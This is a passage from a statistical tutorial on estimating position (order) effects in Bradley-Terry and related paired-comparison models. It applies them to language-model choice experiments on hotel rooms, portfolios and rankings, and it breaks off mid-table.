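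Software packages code the same parameter differently. The guide *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) adds a term δz to the log-odds, with z = 1 if i has the advantage and −1 if j has it, so δ equals b. In the bpcs package by Mattos and Ramos, the parameter applies to the second option, so a bias toward the first slot gives a negative estimate (−1.301 here).

In an ordinary logistic regression, it is easy to make the more serious mistake of coding position as 1 when i comes first and 0 when it comes second, then reading the intercept as the preference. If the outcome is "the chooser took i", the coefficient on position is 2b = 2.602 and the intercept is d − b = −0.405, which looks like a preference for j. Coding position as 1 and −1 makes the intercept equal to d.

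### A fit to three options

Suppose the chooser also compares i and j with the third option, k, and answers each of the six possible questions 100 times. The first four numeric columns are the design matrix used earlier to check identifiability.

| First, second | s_i | s_j | s_k | b | First-slot wins | Fitted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i, j | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 90 | 90.1 |
| j, i | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 60.2 |
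| j, k | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 86 | 86.0 |
| k, j | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 69 | 69.1 |
| i, k | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 94 | 93.8 |
| k, i | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 48 | 47.7 |

The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers under given values of the scores and b. Let n be the number of calls in a row, a the number of first-slot wins, and P the model's probability of a first-slot win. The logarithm of the likelihood, apart from a constant, is the sum over all rows of

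a·ln(P) + (n − a)·ln(1 − P)

Maximum likelihood picks the values that make this sum as large as possible. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each parameter is zero, which gives two kinds of equation:

- For each option, the observed number of wins equals the number the model expects (here 276 for i, 187 for j and 137 for k).
- The observed total of first-slot wins equals the expected total (here 447 out of 600).

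*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) states these equations in terms of home wins in sport. The log-likelihood in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) shows that, for a given design, the estimates depend on the answers only through these totals. If the file lists only each option's wins, the second equation is missing and b cannot be estimated. Schaafsma's *Paired Comparisons with Order-Effects* makes a similar point about a tasting in which a coin toss decides which of two brandies each person drinks first. Recording only the preferred brand, as people usually do, loses relevant information.

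Setting s_k to zero gives these estimates:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| s_i | 1.404 | 0.164 |
| s_j | 0.506 | 0.145 |
| Preference gap between i and j | 0.898 | 0.151 |
| Position effect b | 1.312 | 0.115 |

The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.60 to 1.19, which corresponds to a preference probability of 65% to 77% without a position effect. The gap's standard error, 0.151, can't be calculated from the standard errors of s_i and s_j alone. Both scores are measured against k, so their errors partly cancel in the difference, and treating them as independent would give 0.22.

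The 200 direct comparisons of i and j alone would give a standard error of about 0.20. The comparisons with k reduce it to 0.15, but only if preference gaps are additive and b is the same for every pair. The six questions contribute unequally because each call adds P(1 − P) to the information about its log-odds, an amount that is largest when P = 1/2. For example, 100 calls with i first against k add 5.8 units, while 100 calls in the reverse order add 24.9.

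The fit depends only on the totals, so very different data can produce the same fit. If the first-slot wins in the table were 95, 65, 81, 64, 94 and 48, the totals, estimates and standard errors would all stay the same. But fitting each pair separately would give a position effect of 1.78 for i and j, and 1.01 for j and k. The estimates and standard errors therefore can't show whether a single b is appropriate.

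The standard errors also assume that the answers are independent. If the 100 calls for a question are 20 draws from each of five wordings, and answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of that share is 1.7 times as large as the formula gives. Resampling whole wordings instead of single answers corrects for this, but five wordings are too few for the correction to work well.

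### Home advantage in baseball

The R guide provides a real dataset that anyone can refit. It contains the results of seven baseball teams, with the home team in the role of the first slot:

| | Without home advantage | With home advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee's lead over Baltimore | 1.581 (0.343) | 1.620 (0.347) |
| Cleveland's lead over Baltimore | 0.684 (0.332) | 0.705 (0.335) |
| Home advantage | – | 0.302 (0.131) |
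| Residual deviance | 44.05 | 38.64 |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. A home advantage of 0.302 multiplies the odds by 1.35, so a team would win 57.5% of its home games against an equal opponent. The 95% interval for that multiplier is wide, from 1.05 to 1.75. Adding the home-advantage parameter reduces the deviance, a measure of misfit, by 5.4. If there were no home advantage, a reduction at least that large would occur about 2% of the time.

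All the games contribute to the estimate of home advantage, so its standard error is less than half that of a team's score. Including home advantage raises the leads over Baltimore by only 2% to 3%, close to the shrinkage of b²/4 expected from omitting a small effect in a balanced design. In the running example, b is more than four times as large, so omitting it would shrink the estimated differences much more.

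### The Thurstonian version

In Thurstone's model, the chooser compares two fluctuating impressions and takes the option with the larger one. A position effect shifts the threshold for that decision. The chooser now takes the first option unless the second one's impression is larger by more than b. If m_i and m_j are the average impressions and σ_ij is the standard deviation of the difference between them, the probability of choosing i when it comes first is

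Φ((m_i − m_j + b) / σ_ij)

When i comes second, b has a minus sign. The formula would be the same if the first slot made an option seem better by b and the threshold stayed at zero. Choices alone therefore can't show whether being first makes an option seem better or lowers the standard for choosing it.

With σ_ij = 1 as the unit, the gap in the running example is d = 0.514, as found earlier. Without a position effect, i would win with probability 0.70, compared with 0.71 in the Bradley-Terry model. The position effect b is half the difference between the normal deviates for 90% and 40%, or 0.767. If the options were equally good, the first slot would win 77.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% in the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficients are about 1.7 times as large on the log-odds scale, so values of b from the two models aren't comparable. Bradley likens the choice between the models to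 the choice between logits and probits in biological assays, and *Bradley-Terry Models in R* offers both as settings of the same function.

#### When some comparisons are noisier

Fixing σ_ij at 1 for every pair assumes that all comparisons are equally noisy. Suppose a second pair has the same gap and the same position effect, but the chooser's impressions of its options vary twice as much:

| | σ_ij | Wins when first | Wins when second | Apparent d | Apparent b |
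|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 | 90% | 40% | 0.514 | 0.767 |
| Noisier pair | 2 | 73.9% | 45.0% | 0.257 | 0.384 |

An analyst who assumes equal noise would conclude that position matters half as much in the second pair, although b is the same in both. The apparent gap is also halved, so its ratio to the apparent position effect doesn't change. With only one pair, the analyst can't distinguish greater noise from a smaller gap and a smaller position effect. Bradley-Terry models have the same problem, because raising a language model's temperature also shrinks d and b together.

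### When the chooser can declare a tie

Some studies let the chooser answer that neither option is better. The quick solution is to count each tie as half a win for each option. Butler and Whelan note that this breaks the assumptions behind the likelihood but can work well if the aim is only to estimate strengths.

Davidson and Beaver also showed how to model ties and order together. Let x be d + b when i comes first and d − b when it comes second. The chances of a win for i, a tie and a win for j can then be written in the ratio

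e^(x/2) : ν : e^(−x/2)

where a larger ν means more ties. With ν = 1, the running example becomes:

| | i wins | Tie | j wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| i first | 69.2% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| i second | 26.8% | 32.9% | 40.3% |

Ties are more common when i comes second because the position effect then opposes the preference. The tie rate can therefore change with the order even when ν is constant.

Counting these ties as half wins gives d = 0.58 and b = 0.85. Both have the right sign but are about 35% too small. Discarding the ties leaves the odds for i at 9 and 2/3, which recovers the correct values.

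Discarding ties works under this model because of how it generates them, but it can fail under another model. In the Rao-Kupper model, which Hunter describes, a judge estimates the difference in log-worth with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is within a threshold of zero. With a threshold of 0.69, discarding the ties would raise d from 0.896 to 1.10. Fitting a model of the ties and reporting which one was used is safer than either shortcut. This applies to ties the chooser declares within a single call, not to disagreements between the two orders. Counting those disagreements as ties in Davidson's model doubles the scores.

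Similar models exist for richer answers. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) covers verdicts graded from a strong preference for one option to a strong preference for the other, and allows for dependence between answers from the same rater. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends Davidson's approach to choices among more than two items.

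### Several choosers

Position effects differ so much between language models that a shared b is rarely a good assumption for a group of them. One solution is to estimate a separate b for each chooser, but this requires enough data from each. A hierarchical model is a compromise that assumes the choosers' position effects vary around a common average and pulls each estimate toward that average, most strongly for choosers with few answers.

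Katoch and colleagues let the position effect vary by judge, with a mean of −0.165 and a standard deviation of 0.337. If the effects are normally distributed, about 31% of judges favour the first slot, even though the average effect favours the second. The average may also be unreliable, because claude-v1 appeared in the second slot far more often than in the first, and the reverse was true of llama-13b. Katoch and colleagues attribute part of the position term to this imbalance.

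Pulling b toward an average can also change the estimated preference. Suppose the chooser in the running example has answered only 20 times in each order and is fitted as part of a group with that average and spread. Its estimated position effect would be roughly 0.38 instead of 1.30, and its preference gap would fall from 0.90 to about 0.48. The gap falls because the fit stays closer to i's 40% share in one order, which is measured more precisely on the log-odds scale than its 90% share in the other. With 500 answers in each order, the estimate of b would be about 1.21. If a chooser is unlike the rest of the group, its hierarchical estimate is worth comparing with a separate fit.

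Preferences can also vary between choosers. The bpcs package can model this by letting each chooser's score for an option vary around a common score, and it can include order effects and ties in the same Bayesian model. Mattos and Ramos warn that very wide priors can prevent the fitting algorithm from converging, while very narrow ones build in the assumption that the options have similar scores.

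### A position effect in Hong Kong dollars

Economists often describe options by their attributes instead of giving each option its own score. In these discrete-choice models, the position effect is a constant for one of the alternatives. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study how much language models would pay for features of a hotel room.

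The experiment used all 480 rooms that could be formed from seven attributes, including view, floor, club access and a price of HK$1,600 to HK$3,200. The rooms were paired at random, and three models, run at temperature 0, chose between "Scenario A" and "Scenario B" for a user. Each pair was then presented again with the rooms swapped. Scenario A always came first, so the constant term measures the combined effect of position and label.

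Dividing an attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient converts it into money. Reusens and colleagues do this for the attributes, and the same conversion works for the constant. The published constants are for Scenario B, so a negative value means that choices lean toward the first slot. The last two columns convert the constants into the monetary value of the first slot.

| Model | Constant, first run | Constant, rooms swapped | Value of first slot, first run | Value of first slot, rooms swapped |
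|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.98 | −1.93 | HK$960 | HK$660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.42 | −2.89 | HK$100 | HK$150 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.83 | −HK$20 | −HK$130 |

Gemini has larger position constants than Llama. The fitted model predicts that Gemini would choose the first of two identical rooms 92% or 95% of the time, compared with 88% or 87% for Llama. Yet a price difference of HK$100 to HK$150 would offset Gemini's tendency to choose the first room, while offsetting Llama's would take HK$660 to HK$960. All of Gemini's coefficients are large because the attributes predict its choices very well. Position effects are therefore easier to compare between choosers when measured in money, or as a fraction of a typical preference gap, than by b alone.

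GPT-4o's constant was statistically significant only in the second run. Reusens and colleagues conclude in one place that the model still has an order bias and in another that it has little or none. Both constants measure the same order bias, so fitting one model to all 480 choices would have given a clearer answer than two separate tests.

A model for choices among more than two alternatives needs a separate constant for every position but one. In *The Design of Efficient Stated Choice Experiments*, Bush (2010) develops efficient designs for estimating position effects in Davidson and Beaver's model and a generalised version of it.

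### When a chooser always takes the first slot

Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models but left them out of the main results. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, always chose the first option. More data of the same kind would not help separate preference from position in a model like this.

Suppose a chooser sees a pair 100 times in each order and always picks the first slot. With equal scores and a position term b of 10, the log-likelihood is −0.009, just below its upper limit of zero. With a score gap of 3 in favour of either option and b = 13, it is −0.005. For any gap, raising b moves the log-likelihood closer to zero, so the estimate of b grows without limit and the data don't determine the scores.

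Complete separation occurs when some set of parameter values predicts every observed answer without error. If the values predict some answers perfectly and are neutral about the rest, the separation is quasi-complete. Suppose i wins all 100 calls from the first slot and 40 of 100 from the second. Then the estimates of d and b both go to infinity, while b − d stays at 0.405. Data on other pairs can solve this problem if they give a finite estimate of a shared b.

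Separation can also result from a strong preference. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro always picked the cheaper room, so the price coefficient goes to infinity. The software fails in the same way as it does for Llama 3.2 3B, but a look at the raw answers would show that Gemini's choices follow the options while Llama's follow the slot.

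Sometimes separation affects only some of the estimates. Bradley discusses a taste test with four products in which two always beat the other two. The estimated distance between the two groups is then infinite, but the comparisons within each group still determine which product is better and by how much. If a chooser always takes the first slot, its choices give no information about which options it prefers or by how much.

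Software doesn't always report infinite estimates. Butler and Whelan say they are the usual reason a fitting procedure reaches its limit on the number of steps, and give an algorithm that finds them in advance, including in models with an order effect. A very large standard error is another warning sign. In *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, one fit to fights between lizards gives a lizard a score of 36.7 with a standard error of almost 39 million.

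#### What a penalty can rescue

Penalised estimation subtracts something from the log-likelihood to discourage extreme values. The R guide offers a version called bias reduction, devised by David Firth, which always gives finite estimates and standard errors. For a single pair in both orders, it amounts to the earlier fix of adding half a count to each outcome. If the first slot always wins, the results are:

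| Calls in each order | Estimate of b | Estimate of d | Standard error of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.71 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 5.30 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 7.60 | 0 | 1.00 |

As before, the estimate of b depends on the number of calls, so it doesn't measure the strength of the position effect. The estimate of d is zero only because the penalty treats the two options alike, so it isn't evidence of indifference. The standard error of d makes a gap of 3 look unlikely, but the data fit such a gap well if b is large enough.

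A penalty is more useful when only a small part of the data is extreme. If one option wins all its comparisons in an otherwise varied dataset, the penalty gives it a finite score at the top of the ranking and has little effect on the other scores. The size of the winning option's lead still depends partly on the penalty. Katoch and colleagues add that Firth's method introduces bias in adaptive designs, where earlier results determine which pairs come next. They prefer a correction based on simulated data in these cases.

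In a study with several choosers, suppose one always picks the first slot. If it has its own position term, its estimated b goes to infinity and its answers have no influence on the shared scores. If all choosers share one b, its answers distort the results for everyone. For example, when this chooser and the one from the running example contribute equal numbers of answers, i is chosen 95% of the time in the first slot and 20% in the second. The estimate of b then rises from 1.30 to 2.17, and the estimated preference gap falls from 0.90 to 0.78.

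## Testing whether one constant position effect fits

The fits in the last section used the same b for all pairs of options. An analyst can't tell from those estimates whether b is constant, and has to calculate it separately for each pair.

### Calculating b for each pair

This is easiest with a language model that answers in one token and reveals its scores. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token, and at temperature 1 the difference between two logits is the log-odds between those tokens. Take the score for the option in the first slot, subtract the score for the option in the second, and do this once in each order:

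gap when i comes first = b + d

gap when j comes first = b − d

Half the sum of the two gaps is b, and half their difference is d. In the running example, the gaps are 2.197 and 0.405, so b = 1.301 and d = 0.896, as before.

If b is constant, a plot of b against the size of d is flat, and the average b over the pairs that contain option i is the same for every i. A slope means the position effect changes with the preference gap, and different averages mean some options gain more from coming first.

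Fitting a logistic curve to answers that follow a different curve can produce a slope even when b is constant. Suppose a person follows Thurstone's model with the constant position effect of 0.767 found earlier. Converted to log-odds, that effect is 1.26 for equal options but 1.62 for a pair with a gap of 2.8. One-token answers don't have this problem. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that drawing a token from the logits is equivalent to adding random noise of a particular shape to each logit and taking the highest, which gives exactly the logistic curve. For these answers, only the split into d and a constant b is in doubt.

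The other is sampling error. An analyst working from repeated draws calculates b and d from the same two shares, so their errors are correlated. In the running example, with 100 draws in each order, the correlation is about 0.45, and it is stronger for larger gaps. Pairs whose d is too high by chance will therefore tend to have a b that is too high as well.

### Options that gain different amounts from the first slot

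A more flexible model gives each option two scores, f for the first slot and g for the second. The chooser then compares the f of whichever option comes first with the g of the other:

log-odds of choosing i when i comes first = f_i − g_j

log-odds of choosing i when i comes second = g_i − f_j

Butler and Whelan describe this model for sports, where it treats each team as two competitors, one at home and one away. The fitted model matches each team's home wins and away wins separately, not just its total wins.

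Averaging the two log-odds gives (f_i + g_i)/2 − (f_j + g_j)/2, so a design with balanced orders recovers each option's mean score, (f + g)/2. Take two options with the same mean:

| | First-slot score f | Second-slot score g | Mean | Wins against k when first | Wins against k when second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 2 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| j | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The rival k has a score of 1 in both slots. By the mean, i and j tie. By first-slot scores i leads, and by second-slot scores j leads. All three statements are correct, and more data wouldn't favour any of them. The tie comes from giving both slots equal weight, which is a choice about what to call the preference. Someone who wants to predict choices on a page that always shows the new option first needs f. (Whether slot-dependent scores could reflect something the chooser values is a separate question.)

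Comparing only i with j can't reveal any of this. The chooser takes i 73% of the time when i comes first and 27% when it comes second, exactly as it would with no preference and a constant b of 1. A check needs at least three options, with each pair compared in both orders, since that gives six log-odds for five unknowns.

Comparing each option with a copy of itself gives a simpler check. The position effect b for a pair is the average of f − g for its two options, so for two copies of one option it is that option's own f − g. The b for i against j should therefore lie halfway between the b for two copies of i (here 2) and the b for two copies of j (here 0).

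### Effects that grow with strength

Two scores per option can be too many for a small dataset. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, adds only one parameter to the constant effect. He starts from chess, where White moves first and strong players may be better at using that advantage. If m is the average strength of the two players, the position effect is

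b = (α₀ + α₁·m) / 2

This is a special case of the f and g model in which an option's advantage from coming first rises linearly with its strength. The position effect therefore depends on the two options' combined strength rather than on the gap between them. In chess, for example, the effect can differ between a pair of grandmasters and a pair of beginners even if the gap in strength is the same in both pairs.

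Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open between 2006 and 2019. The estimate of α₀ was 0.363, with a 95% interval from 0.289 to 0.434, so White clearly has an advantage. The estimate of α₁ was 0.037, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.074. Between two average players, White wins 54.5% of the games that don't end in a draw. Between two players with a strength of 2 (a rating of about 1,850), White wins 55.4%.

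Glickman also compared versions of the model by a criterion called DIC, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, with lower values being better. The full model scored 43,821 and the version with a constant advantage scored 44,086, a gap far above the 2 or 3 points that analysts usually look for. But the version with no advantage for White scored 43,956, better than the constant one. That makes little sense when the interval for α₀ is so far from zero, and it suggests that these DIC values are too unstable to settle the question. The interval for α₁ is better evidence, and it only just reaches zero. The chance of a draw depends on strength more clearly, since the interval for that slope runs from 0.103 to 0.138. With White's advantage removed, the fitted formula gives a 24% chance of a draw between two average players and 28% between the stronger two. (Glickman prints 49% for the stronger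 pair, but his calculation doesn't use a strength of 2 throughout.)

### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster provide the most detailed test of a constant b in language models. They asked seven open-weight and five proprietary models to choose between two portfolios, each described by its expected return (2% to 18%) and its standard deviation (10% to 55%). The models had to answer "A" or "B" in one token, without reasoning. Portfolio A always came first, so b includes any effect of the label, although using random tokens as labels made no meaningful difference. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly for the open-weight models and mostly relied on 20 to 50 draws per question for the proprietary ones.

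They showed each pair in both orders and used the half-difference to remove the position effect. After that correction, all twelve models were risk-averse and preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk than the other.

They also paired each of the 170 portfolios with itself. Their reflexivity index is 1 if both labels get the same probability and 0 if one label gets all of it. For a single question it equals 2/(1 + e^|b|), so it can be converted into a position effect. The first column of numbers below gives the position effect converted from each open-weight model's average index, which is a lower bound on the average size of b. The other columns come from pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a higher risk.

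| Model | Size of b, identical portfolios | b, selected pairs | b, random pairs | Spread of b by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | over 10 | −0.57 | −0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 7.7 | 1.38 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 0.30 | −0.99 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.1 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

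An algorithm chose the 680 selected pairs to measure risk aversion precisely. The random pairs come from ten random samples of the same size, and the column gives the average over the ten, which agreed closely with one another. But Qwen 3 8B leaned toward the first portfolio in the selected pairs and toward the second in all ten random samples. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that the model's single b is an average over whichever pairs the study includes.

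To compute the last column, they sorted the pairs into three groups by expected difficulty, averaged b within each group, and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. This spread is larger than the size of b in the random pairs for Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and Ministral. Llama 3.1 70B comes closest to a constant effect.

The identical portfolios are a harder test of a constant position effect, and most of the models fail it badly. Qwen 3 8B strongly favoured the first of two identical portfolios but leaned towards the second in random pairs. If scores depended on the slot, b for a pair should lie halfway between the values for its two portfolios when each is compared with itself, so slot-dependent scores can't easily explain this reversal. Even Llama 3.1 70B, whose b hardly varied with difficulty, had an effect at least three times as large when the portfolios were identical. Two copies of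 the same text therefore seem to be a special case, not just the closest possible pair. Measuring b on identical options and subtracting it from comparisons made in one order would overcorrect the results for most of these models.

Wording changes the effect too. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their sentences with a compact list, the probability that Ministral assigned to its favoured label for identical portfolios fell from 96% to 64%. For Gemma 2, a more neutral wording raised the corresponding probability from 60% to 91%.

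Letting the models reason didn't remove the position effect. In the four models tested, b for the selected pairs rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 and from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral, and reversed sign for Qwen 3 8B, from 0.30 to −1.14. Some of these changes reflect a change of scale, because reasoning made the models respond more strongly to everything. Llama's response to a percentage point of return grew almost fivefold, but its position effect grew fifteenfold. These values are also harder to interpret than the others, because the scores come after the reasoning.

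#### How well the preferences held up

The preference estimates were much more stable than b. Moving from the selected pairs to random ones changed each open-weight model's estimated risk aversion by at most 12%, even for Qwen 3 8B, whose b changed sign. The half-difference removes each pair's own b, so b doesn't have to be constant across pairs.

The fit was less stable. A simple formula for risk and return explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the corrected gaps for the pairs the algorithm selected, but only 48% to 71% for the random pairs. The algorithm chose portfolios that were far apart, and large differences are easier to explain.

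A preference gap can also depend on which other options are available. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and risk, which should leave the log-odds between the original two unchanged. It shifted them by at least 2.7 on average for Gemma 4, but by only about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. They write that models with severe position bias had the largest shifts. But the two published indices correlate at only about 0.24 across the twelve models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had one of the worst results for identical portfolios but one of the better ones here.

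In one experiment, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two known levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and their method estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456. They say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors both lie well outside, about four standard errors from the estimates. The estimates are still close in absolute terms. However, the training also penalised any difference between the two orders and almost eliminated the position effect, so this success doesn't show that the method can recover a preference when b is large.

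### A larger effect or a closer choice

Buchanan and Foster also counted how often an open-weight model favoured the same slot in both orders, which happens whenever b is larger than d in absolute value.

| Type of pair | Average size of d | Same slot in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
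| The two have equal estimated utility | 1.8 | 42% |

No model favoured the same slot in any of the 1,260 pairs with a clearly better portfolio. In one place, Buchanan and Foster write that position bias appears only when the portfolios are identical, and so has no economic consequences. The 14% of pairs in which order decided how much risk the model took contradict this.

The table shows where position changes the choice, but it doesn't show that b is larger for close pairs. A constant b would produce the same pattern, as it did for the flip rates earlier. So would a b that shrinks as the gap grows, or even one that increases:

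| | Preference gap d | Position effect b | i chosen when first | i chosen when second | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair | 0.5 | 1.3 | 86% | 31% | 64% |
| Distant pair, smaller b | 3 | 0.5 | 97% | 92% | 10% |
| Distant pair, same b | 3 | 1.3 | 99% | 85% | 16% |
| Distant pair, larger b | 3 | 2.6 | 99.6% | 60% | 40% |

The flip rate is lower for the distant pair in every case, including the one where b has doubled, so an analyst needs the value of b for each pair to tell the cases apart. Measured by b, the position effect varies with difficulty in most of the seven models, but by less than the rise from 0% to 42% might suggest.

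### Likelihood-ratio tests and held-out pairs

When the data are sampled choices, some variation in b is due to chance. A likelihood-ratio test can show whether there is more than that, by checking whether a more flexible model improves on the constant-b model's fit by more than chance would produce. Yan refers readers to H. A. David's 1988 book on paired comparisons for details of such tests.

The three-option example from the last section shows how weak these tests can be. In its second set of counts (95, 65, 81, 64, 94 and 48 first-slot wins out of 100), fitting each pair separately gives b = 1.78 for i and j but 1.01 for j and k. The constant-b model has a deviance of 7.3. Six counts and three fitted parameters leave three degrees of freedom, so chance alone would produce a deviance at least that large about 6% of the time. A test at the usual 5% level would therefore not reject a constant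 b.

Testing against a more specific alternative gives stronger evidence that the position effect is not constant. Giving each pair its own b, while keeping the scores additive, reduces the deviance by about 7.1 for two extra parameters. If b were constant, a reduction at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. More data would also strengthen the evidence. With the same shares and 200 calls per question, the general test would give a p-value of 0.2% instead of 6%. Butler and Whelan make the same point about sport, where a single home advantage often seems to fit only because there are too few games to detect a misfit.

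The test assumes independent answers, so it rejects too often when the answers are repeated draws from a few wordings. It doesn't suit logits, because they have no sampling error. Even a trivial departure from a constant b is then real, and the question is whether it is large enough to matter.

Held-out prediction shows more directly how far the data depart from a constant position effect. In the same example, i wins 95% of the time when it comes first against j. The other two pairs have an average b of 1.17, which predicts that i will win 64% of the time when it comes second, but it wins 35%. To test additivity as well, the analyst has to hold out whole pairs, because a model trained on some of a pair's answers can predict the rest well by memorising that pair's shares.

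### Cycles and more than one ordering

The additive model also assumes that one set of scores underlies all the choices. If so, and if the noise is independent and equally large for every option, the preferences must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, i beats k at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two.

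*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests this condition on seven open-weight models. Each model compared all pairs within each of four sets of 50 items: jokes, US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In nearly all combinations of model and task, violations of the condition were larger than in data simulated from a single ordering. Some violations were cycles. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

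Position effects could cause some of these violations. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both orders protects against a constant b, but not against one that varies from pair to pair. Suppose i leads j by 0.5 and j leads k by 0.5, with no position effect in either pair, while i against k has a gap of 1 and a position effect of 3. The averages are 62%, 62% and 55%. The 55% should be at least 62%, so the condition fails even though the scores form a perfect ordering.

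The study therefore repeated the test within each order and each wording, and the excess violations remained. But this control creates a problem of its own. Within one order, the item with the lower number in the file always comes first, so even a constant b can produce a cycle. Take three items with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and the usual b of 1.301:

| Lower-numbered item first | Log-odds of the first item | Winner |
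|---|---|---|
| Item 1, then item 2 | −1 + 1.301 = 0.301 | Item 1, 57% |
| Item 2, then item 3 | −1 + 1.301 = 0.301 | Item 2, 57% |
| Item 1, then item 3 | −2 + 1.301 = −0.699 | Item 3, 67% |

The study sorted the cities from largest to smallest, which partly protects the city data. When the larger city comes first, size and position favour the same answer, so a constant b creates no violations for a model that ranks the cities correctly. The excess was still positive for all seven models under every wording and in both orders, although it was close to zero for Qwen 3.6 35B. Letter bias could also have caused the excess, because each pair kept the same two letters throughout.

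A cleaner test would calculate d for each pair from both orders and check whether the values are consistent. Buchanan and Foster do this for portfolios, though they check only the direction of each preference. When a model preferred the first portfolio to the second and the second to the third, it also preferred the first to the third in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Portfolios described by two numbers may be easier to rank consistently than jokes.

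#### Predicting choices with several orderings

*Multiple latent orderings* proposes that a model switches between several internally consistent orderings. For each answer, its statistical model picks one of up to five orderings at random, then generates the answer from that ordering's Bradley-Terry probabilities or, sometimes, from a coin toss. To test this, the researchers divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. In most cases, the statistical model with several orderings predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as the one with a single ordering, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

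The fitted orderings sometimes show where a model is inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the ordering it used most. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Four of the 28 fits to language models did not converge properly, and in simulations the method became less accurate with five orderings.

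Several orderings can't fully explain the excess violations, however. For Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas and OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the method found just one ordering, yet both had clear excess violations. One ordering can't produce these under the fitted model, so there must be another cause, such as unequal noise or position effects that vary between pairs. The fitted model has no position term and would treat many of the answers that follow the slot as coin tosses.

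A mixture of orderings can also make a constant b look variable. Suppose a chooser has a position effect of 1.301 in both orderings and uses each half the time. In one ordering i leads j by 3, and in the other j leads i by 1. Over many calls, the chooser takes i 78% of the time when i comes first and 47% when it comes second. The usual calculation then gives b = 0.70 and d = 0.57, although the true position effect is 1.301 and the average gap is 1. If the two orderings had the same gap for another pair, the calculation would give the correct b for that pair. A plot of b across pairs would then show a clear difference between the two pairs, even though they have the same position effect.

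## Whether always choosing the same slot means indifference

When a chooser takes the same slot in both orders, each option wins once. So far this has counted as a position effect, to be removed before measuring the preference. *Utility Engineering* instead argues that a model with no preference, when forced to answer "A" or "B", always gives the same letter, so "always A" is a way of expressing indifference.

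Averaging the two orders gives such a pair a score of 50–50. This is the right score if choosing the same slot both times means indifference, but otherwise it can hide a real preference.

### A car or $3,000

The most intuitive evidence comes from GPT-4o's choices between a car and various amounts of money. It chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, regardless of which option was listed first. When the amount was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. The suggested explanation is that GPT-4o has no strong preference between the car and $3,000, so it defaults to "A".

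*Utility Engineering* also reports that, across a wide range of models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices markedly better after averaging over the two orders. And when neither option clearly won, a model's answers tended to lean the same way from pair to pair, toward "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Since "A" always came first, the lean could be toward the letter or the slot.)

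A habit for breaking ties would produce a lean in one direction, but so would a constant position effect. The better predictions don't separate the two explanations either. The chooser from the discussion of flip rates, with no randomness, a position effect of 1 and gaps spread evenly from −4 to 4, follows the slot on 25% of pairs, although it prefers one option in practically all of them. If each pair appears in one random order, even perfect scores predict only 87.5% of its choices, because they are right half the time on the pairs that the slot decides. Averaging the two orders turns those pairs into 50–50 results that no longer depend on the random order, so the fit improves without any indifference. It would be more informative to compare averaging with a model that keeps the orders separate and includes a position term.

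The car example has the same weakness. Here is an invented chooser whose preference gap in favour of the money is 10 × ln(amount / $2,500), with a constant position effect of 5:

| Amount | Preference gap | Takes the money when it is "A" | Takes the money when it is "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
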